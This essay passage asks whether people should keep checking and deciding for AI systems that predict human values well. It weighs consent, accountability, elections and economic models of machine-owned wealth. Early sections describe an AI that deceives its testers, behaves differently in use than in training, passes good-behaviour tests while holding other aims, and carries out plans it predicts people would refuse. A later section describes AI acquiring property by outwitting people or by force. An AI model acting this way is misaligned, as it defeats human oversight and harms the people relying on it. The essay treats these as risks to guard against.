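Bridgers's other reply is harder to answer. Even a system that predicted human values perfectly, she wrote, might learn to deceive people, and it might behave differently in use than in training. The critic's proposal works only if the AI obeys the verdict it predicts. An AI with other aims could correctly predict that the committee would refuse its plan, and carry it out anyway. A real committee at least finds out about the plan and can object, provided that it has the power to stop the AI and the AI describes the plan honestly.

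The critic also argued that real people are easier to manipulate than a prediction built into how the AI makes decisions. This is a fair point, given how well AI persuades people in experiments, and it means that a human meeting offers less protection than it seems to. But the prediction protects people only if they have good reason to believe that it governs what the AI does. Bridgers and her colleagues don't want people to approve every decision the AI makes in use, and they accept that relying on the AI might be safer in some settings. They object to handing over all control before anyone has good reason to believe that the prediction governs the AI.

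### What would end the need for checking

These arguments still leave people the role of checking AI. Even if an AI understood people better than they understood themselves, they would check it because they couldn't be sure it pursued what it knew they wanted. Reliable evidence that it did would end this role, and nothing the AI learned about people's wants would count as such evidence.

Greater knowledge of human values may make it harder to tell whether an assistant will act on them. Suppose that 90% of assistants would act on what their users want and always pass a test of good behavior, while the rest have other aims. If those with other aims understand people poorly, they often fail to see what the testers are looking for and pass only 20% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that an assistant is trustworthy from 90% to 98%. But if they know people well enough to pass 90% of the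 time, a pass raises that chance only to 91%. People who check an assistant's work by reading it face the same difficulty, so keeping humans involved doesn't remove it.

Better evidence would have to be something an AI couldn't easily produce just by being good at pleasing people. Kovarik said he would become more optimistic if developers could, without adding separate filters, make language models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules. Barnett thought a complete solution would require at least understanding how AI systems work inside, and in 2023 he didn't think researchers were close. Lindsey's recent report that alignment training often generalizes poorly suggests developers still lack the evidence they need.

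The firm in the contract example could stop checking without proof, once it had good grounds to believe that fewer than 2.5% of contracts contained a serious mistake. If a mistake could do a thousand times as much harm, a check that cost $50 would be worthwhile until the rate fell below one in 40,000, so people would probably keep checking the most dangerous work long after they stopped reading contracts. If Harriet had evidence that good about her assistant, she could stop watching what it did with her apartment, although it might still have to ask her whether she wanted to sell.

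## Who should decide, if AI knows as well as people do

Suppose Harriet has good evidence that her assistant will act on what she wants. Suppose also that it can predict as well as she can what she would decide after thinking a matter through. It expects her to agree to sell her apartment this spring. Most people would still want it to ask her first, even though her answer would give it no new information.

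One economist calls reasons of this kind "moral limits" on automation. He was asking what paid work would remain if machines did every useful task better than people, and he separates these limits from tastes. People like hand-brewed coffee and still watch humans play chess although computers play better, but nobody thinks it would be wrong for a machine to brew the coffee. Many people do think a human should pass a prison sentence or decide whether to fire a weapon.

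Some of these reasons are about outcomes. For example, people may want a human judge because she can explain her decisions. That reason weakens as AI improves, since an AI may come to explain its decisions better than a judge who relies on experience and instinct. Only reasons about the process itself still apply however much AI improves, and even people who hold them may find them harder to defend as AI's results get better.

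Suppose a tribunal hears 1,000 appeals a year from people who have been refused a disability benefit, and a decision counts as wrong if a careful panel with plenty of time would have decided otherwise. If human judges and AI would each get 100 appeals wrong, even a slight preference for having people decide is enough reason to keep the judges, as long as they cost no more. If AI would get only 40 wrong, keeping the judges means 60 more wrong decisions a year, and anyone who wants to keep them has to argue that having people decide justifies those extra errors.

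### Questions without a factual answer

In *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), Bruce Schneier, a security expert who co-wrote a book on AI and democracy, argues that people should decide questions on which values conflict. He thinks anyone would accept an AI that was demonstrably better than a doctor at diagnosing cancer, because whether a tumor is cancerous is a matter of fact. But no fact settles which immigration policy is right, or whether one neighbor's right to play music outweighs another's right to quiet. He suggests that people could work out the rules, let machines apply them, and decide the hard cases themselves.

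An AI could still predict what the building's residents would decide if they met and talked it over, just as it could predict Helen's decision to go home. Schneier's distinction is therefore a better argument for people's right to decide such questions than for any claim about human skill.

### An election replaced by a forecast

A town with 20,000 voters has to choose between two candidates for mayor, Ruiz and Blake. An AI that knows the voters well predicts every ballot, and the council proposes to save the cost of an election by appointing the predicted winner.

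The council would need to know whether the AI's mistakes favor one candidate, as well as how many it makes. Suppose 10,200 people would vote for Ruiz and 9,800 for Blake. An AI that is right about 95% of ballots and makes its mistakes at random will almost certainly name Ruiz, because its mistakes about the two sides nearly cancel. But a more accurate AI, right about 98.5% of ballots, will name Blake if all 300 of its mistakes are Ruiz voters counted as Blake voters. The town could guard against this by occasionally holding a real election, at random times, and comparing the result with the AI's.

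If the forecast passes every such test, the town gets the mayor it would have elected, without holding a vote. But nobody has given Ruiz the job. In an election, the voters' actions determine the result, even if they change their minds in the booth or vote out of spite. Under the forecast, a voter can't do anything that counts as choosing, and can only hold opinions for the AI to detect.

Elections also let losers demand a recount, and they make it hard for one person to fix the result. Whoever runs the AI might be able to fix its decisions much more easily. These are good reasons to keep elections, but they concern outcomes. Better security and more testing would therefore weaken them, though the AI would still lack authorization.

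### Consent, accountability and solidarity

A correct prediction that someone would consent isn't consent. A surgeon who notices a harmless mole during an operation may be sure that the patient would want it removed, but she should normally wait until he wakes up and ask, however accurate her predictions are.

However, people can consent in advance and to many things at once. Harriet could let her assistant make any decision involving less than $500, and it would then act with her consent on matters she never hears about. Consent therefore protects her right to hand over decisions and take them back, and using that right may take very little of her time. The town's voters could likewise hold one last election on whether to replace elections with forecasts. But some of them would vote against it, and children would grow up under an arrangement they had never voted on. The town could reverse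 its choice only if it kept a way to hold real elections.

Accountability can mean that somebody compensates people for mistakes, which a firm or an insurer can do whether a person or an AI made the decision. It can also mean that somebody explains the mistake, apologizes and perhaps resigns, and a family harmed by a decision may want this as well as money. An AI can write an apology, but it has no career to lose. This reason for having a person decide doesn't depend on how often the AI is wrong.

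A government minister answers for thousands of decisions that her officials make without consulting her. Accountability therefore requires a person in charge, but that person need not make each decision. They do need the power to overrule or stop the AI, because otherwise they would only be taking the blame for decisions they couldn't change.

The philosopher John Tasioulas sees a form of solidarity in one human being judging another, since both are rational beings. This seems most persuasive in a criminal court, where the judge could in principle have been the defendant. No improvement in AI sentencing would supply that solidarity. It seems much less important for a parking fine. If the solidarity is for the defendant's benefit, he should be able to give it up, and he might well prefer an AI judge if he expects human judges to be harsh on people like him. But of all these reasons for having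 people decide, solidarity comes closest to guaranteeing paid work, because it requires a human judge to sit through every hearing.

### Making up one's own mind

People may also value reaching a moral view for themselves. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, begins with someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. She can ask a friend whether animals suffer and simply believe the answer, but it seems odd for her to do the same when she asks whether eating them is wrong. Hills calls a moral verdict given without reasons "pure moral testimony".

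Her own explanation of the oddity is that such a verdict doesn't bring moral understanding, which she treats as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case with some different details. People acquire these abilities mainly through practice, much as they learn to ride a bicycle.

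Understanding also affects an action's moral worth. Immanuel Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right. He does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, so in her view his action lacks moral worth. People who took all their moral verdicts from an AI would be like this shopkeeper, however accurate the AI was.

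Other philosophers find this too strict. Hills reports that Julia Markovits replies that a patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it has a good reason to do so, and that acting on moral testimony can be worthy in the same way. The disagreement matters less here because Hills doesn't think everyone should always judge for themselves.

She regards moral understanding as an ideal, but people with poor judgment may do better to follow instructions, just as someone who can't stop after one glass of wine shouldn't copy a friend who can.

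Hills also distinguishes deferring to a verdict from taking advice, in which a person weighs the reasons she hears. An AI that gave its reasons might therefore help people understand more. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) argues that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad, and that people wouldn't necessarily understand more by ignoring reliable testimony.

### When refusing help harms someone else

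Hills discusses an example from the philosopher Karen Jones about a man named Peter, who opposes sexism and racism but is bad at recognizing them except in the most blatant cases. When women he knows call some people who want to join their group sexist, he sometimes can't see why, even after they explain. Jones thinks he should take their word for it. If he insists on working it out for himself, he may gain some moral understanding, but the women have to live with his mistakes.

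The same objection applies to the tribunal. A judge who ignores a more accurate AI to exercise her own moral understanding puts the claimants at greater risk of a wrong decision. Some philosophers go further than Jones and hold that a person who doesn't know what is right may take the word of someone who does, even without a special excuse such as Peter's.

This objection seems right about decisions that mainly affect other people. The judge gets the value of judging for oneself, while people who have applied for a benefit bear the 60 extra mistakes. The tribunal could let each claimant choose between a human judge with a 10% error rate and an AI with a 4% error rate. Those who cared about being heard by a person could accept the extra risk for themselves. Harriet's apartment is different, because she would bear most of the consequences of her own mistake.

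But predicting people's verdicts is not the same as knowing what is right. If nearly everyone in a society would approve of something cruel even after reflection, an AI that predicted their verdicts perfectly would approve of it too. Peter should listen to the women because they notice something he misses, regardless of how many people agree with them. An AI that only matches people's considered verdicts can correct mistakes they make through haste or inconsistency, but it has no special authority to correct their values.

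### Authority without a wage

Even if these reasons gave people the final say on everything that matters, most of them wouldn't earn anything from it.

| Who decides | Why the decision counts | Who pays them to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Harriet, about her apartment | She owns it | Nobody |
| Customers | They are spending their own money | Nobody |
| Shareholders | They own the company | Nobody, though they may receive profits |
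| Voters | They are citizens | Nobody |
| Judges | The law gives them the power | The state |
| Executives | The owners appointed them | The company |

Customers, shareholders and voters already direct much of what the economy produces without earning a wage for it. The people in the table who earn a salary for deciding are making decisions on behalf of others. Harriet, like Rosa with her picture of a café, is the authority only on what she herself wants. She could sell information about herself, as people do when they join a focus group, but an AI that already predicts her verdicts has no reason to buy it.

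A person can therefore earn a living from specification only if a client who could use an AI hires her anyway. The law might require a human, as it could for judges. The client might want someone who can be held accountable for the decision, or might like dealing with people. Someone who is dying may want a companion who feels something about it as well as understanding it. These are real sources of work, but they don't depend on the person knowing more than the AI. Pay would depend on how many such jobs there were and how many people competed for them, as with any other work in which people keep only a comparative advantage.

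Very few people might be enough to supply the human judgment AI needs. *Distilled Human Judgment*, a post by an employee of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, describes a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but manages only 100, and AI models that extend her judgments to the rest. If each assignment takes 15 minutes, she works for 25 hours. She might need to grade more if the assignments became more varied, but not just because there were 100,000 of them. The foundation has used competitions to test this method for dividing money among open-source software projects and spotting fake accounts.

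A society could choose to involve more people in decisions than it needs. It might pay thousands of citizens to sit on panels because it values broad participation. The number of these jobs would then reflect a political choice.

### If the buyers aren't human

Customers can direct production only while they have money. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an economy in which machines could produce 10,000 units of fish and coconuts, but the owners want only 200 and nobody else can afford any, so most of the machines stand idle. An AI in this economy might know exactly what everyone else wanted to eat, but no firm would have a reason to produce it.

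In this example demand still comes from people, even if only a few. Anton Korinek, the economist who modeled wages under full automation with Suh, has argued that demand need not come from people. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, treats people and machines alike as entities that absorb resources, supply labor and grow in number. He told the Darden School of Business (*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*) that people consume food and machines absorb electricity, but "the basic economic function is the same." Machines that bought chips and power to maintain and copy themselves would create demand without being conscious or serving any human customer.

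Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives a simple model of this:

Y = T^α (AʰLʰ + AᵐLᵐ)^(1−α).

Y is output, T is a fixed resource such as land, Lʰ and Lᵐ are the numbers of people and machines, and Aʰ and Aᵐ are their productivities. The exponent α is the share of output that goes to the resource's owners. Each population grows until its members have just enough to maintain themselves.

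Suppose α is one half, people and machines are equally productive, and output is 100 times the square root of their combined number. A person needs 10 units of output a year and a machine needs one. In the long run, the economy can settle in any of these states.

| | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are no machines | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| People own all the land | 278 | 2,222 | 5,000 |
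| Machines own all the land | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

When people own the land, the economy can support almost three times as many people with machines as without them. But an extra worker adds only one unit of output, so wages cover a tenth of what each person needs and rent covers the rest. If machines own the land, wages fall to half a unit, which people can't survive on. The economy then produces twice as much as before, entirely for machines. Knowing what humans want would be worthless in that economy, because no buyer would have a use for it.

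Korinek proves more generally that as machines keep improving, human wages and the human population fall toward zero unless at least one of three conditions holds: people keep all the property, machines have no use for the land and other resources that people's goods require, or machines need something that only human labor can help produce. Specifying what humans want wouldn't meet the last condition, because machines that produce for themselves don't need to know it.

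The model is extreme, because people in rich societies don't keep having children until everybody is at subsistence, and an AI would first have to acquire property. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, suggests that it could do so legally, by being more productive or more patient than people, or illegally, by outwitting them or using force. His possible remedies include a regular subsistence income for people and property that only humans may hold. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider it possible that within a decade AI agents will carry out long, complex tasks across the economy with little direct oversight, and ask what institutions markets would then need. The model shows that people's role in directing production depends on their property and political power, so being the best judges of their own wants wouldn't protect them if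 they lost both. It doesn't show that machines will take over.

### Leaving the goals to people

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed in 2025 that AI should be the engine and humans the steering wheel. People would set the goals and supply a few careful judgments, while many AIs competed to pursue those goals. The method the Ethereum Foundation has tried with its competitions follows the same idea. Because the AIs compete under open rules, people don't have to trust any single system or company with all the decisions.

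Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), released for public consultation in September, would have AI models work within limits that people set, as do the principles that OpenAI and Anthropic have written for their models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide the development of models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

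THE Journal, an education technology magazine, reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Suppose Harriet has forbidden her assistant to contact buyers directly, and it correctly predicts that she would make an exception for a very good offer. Under this ranking, it would still have to ask her first, even if the offer expired before she replied.

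If such a rule is meant to protect people from AI with the wrong aims, the case for it depends on outcomes and should weaken as evidence of AI's trustworthiness improves. Suleyman seems to want something more permanent. *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first* reports his view that a "humanist superintelligence" can't have total autonomy or the ability to improve itself or set its own goals.

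Neither proposal requires people to know their own wants better than AI does, and neither guarantees jobs for many people. Buterin's requires enough judges to keep the competing AIs on course, and Microsoft's requires someone with the authority to instruct and stop the model. Both also leave open which people set the goals. An AI that never sets its own goals could be just as obedient to the few owners in Imas's economy as to a town's 20,000 voters.
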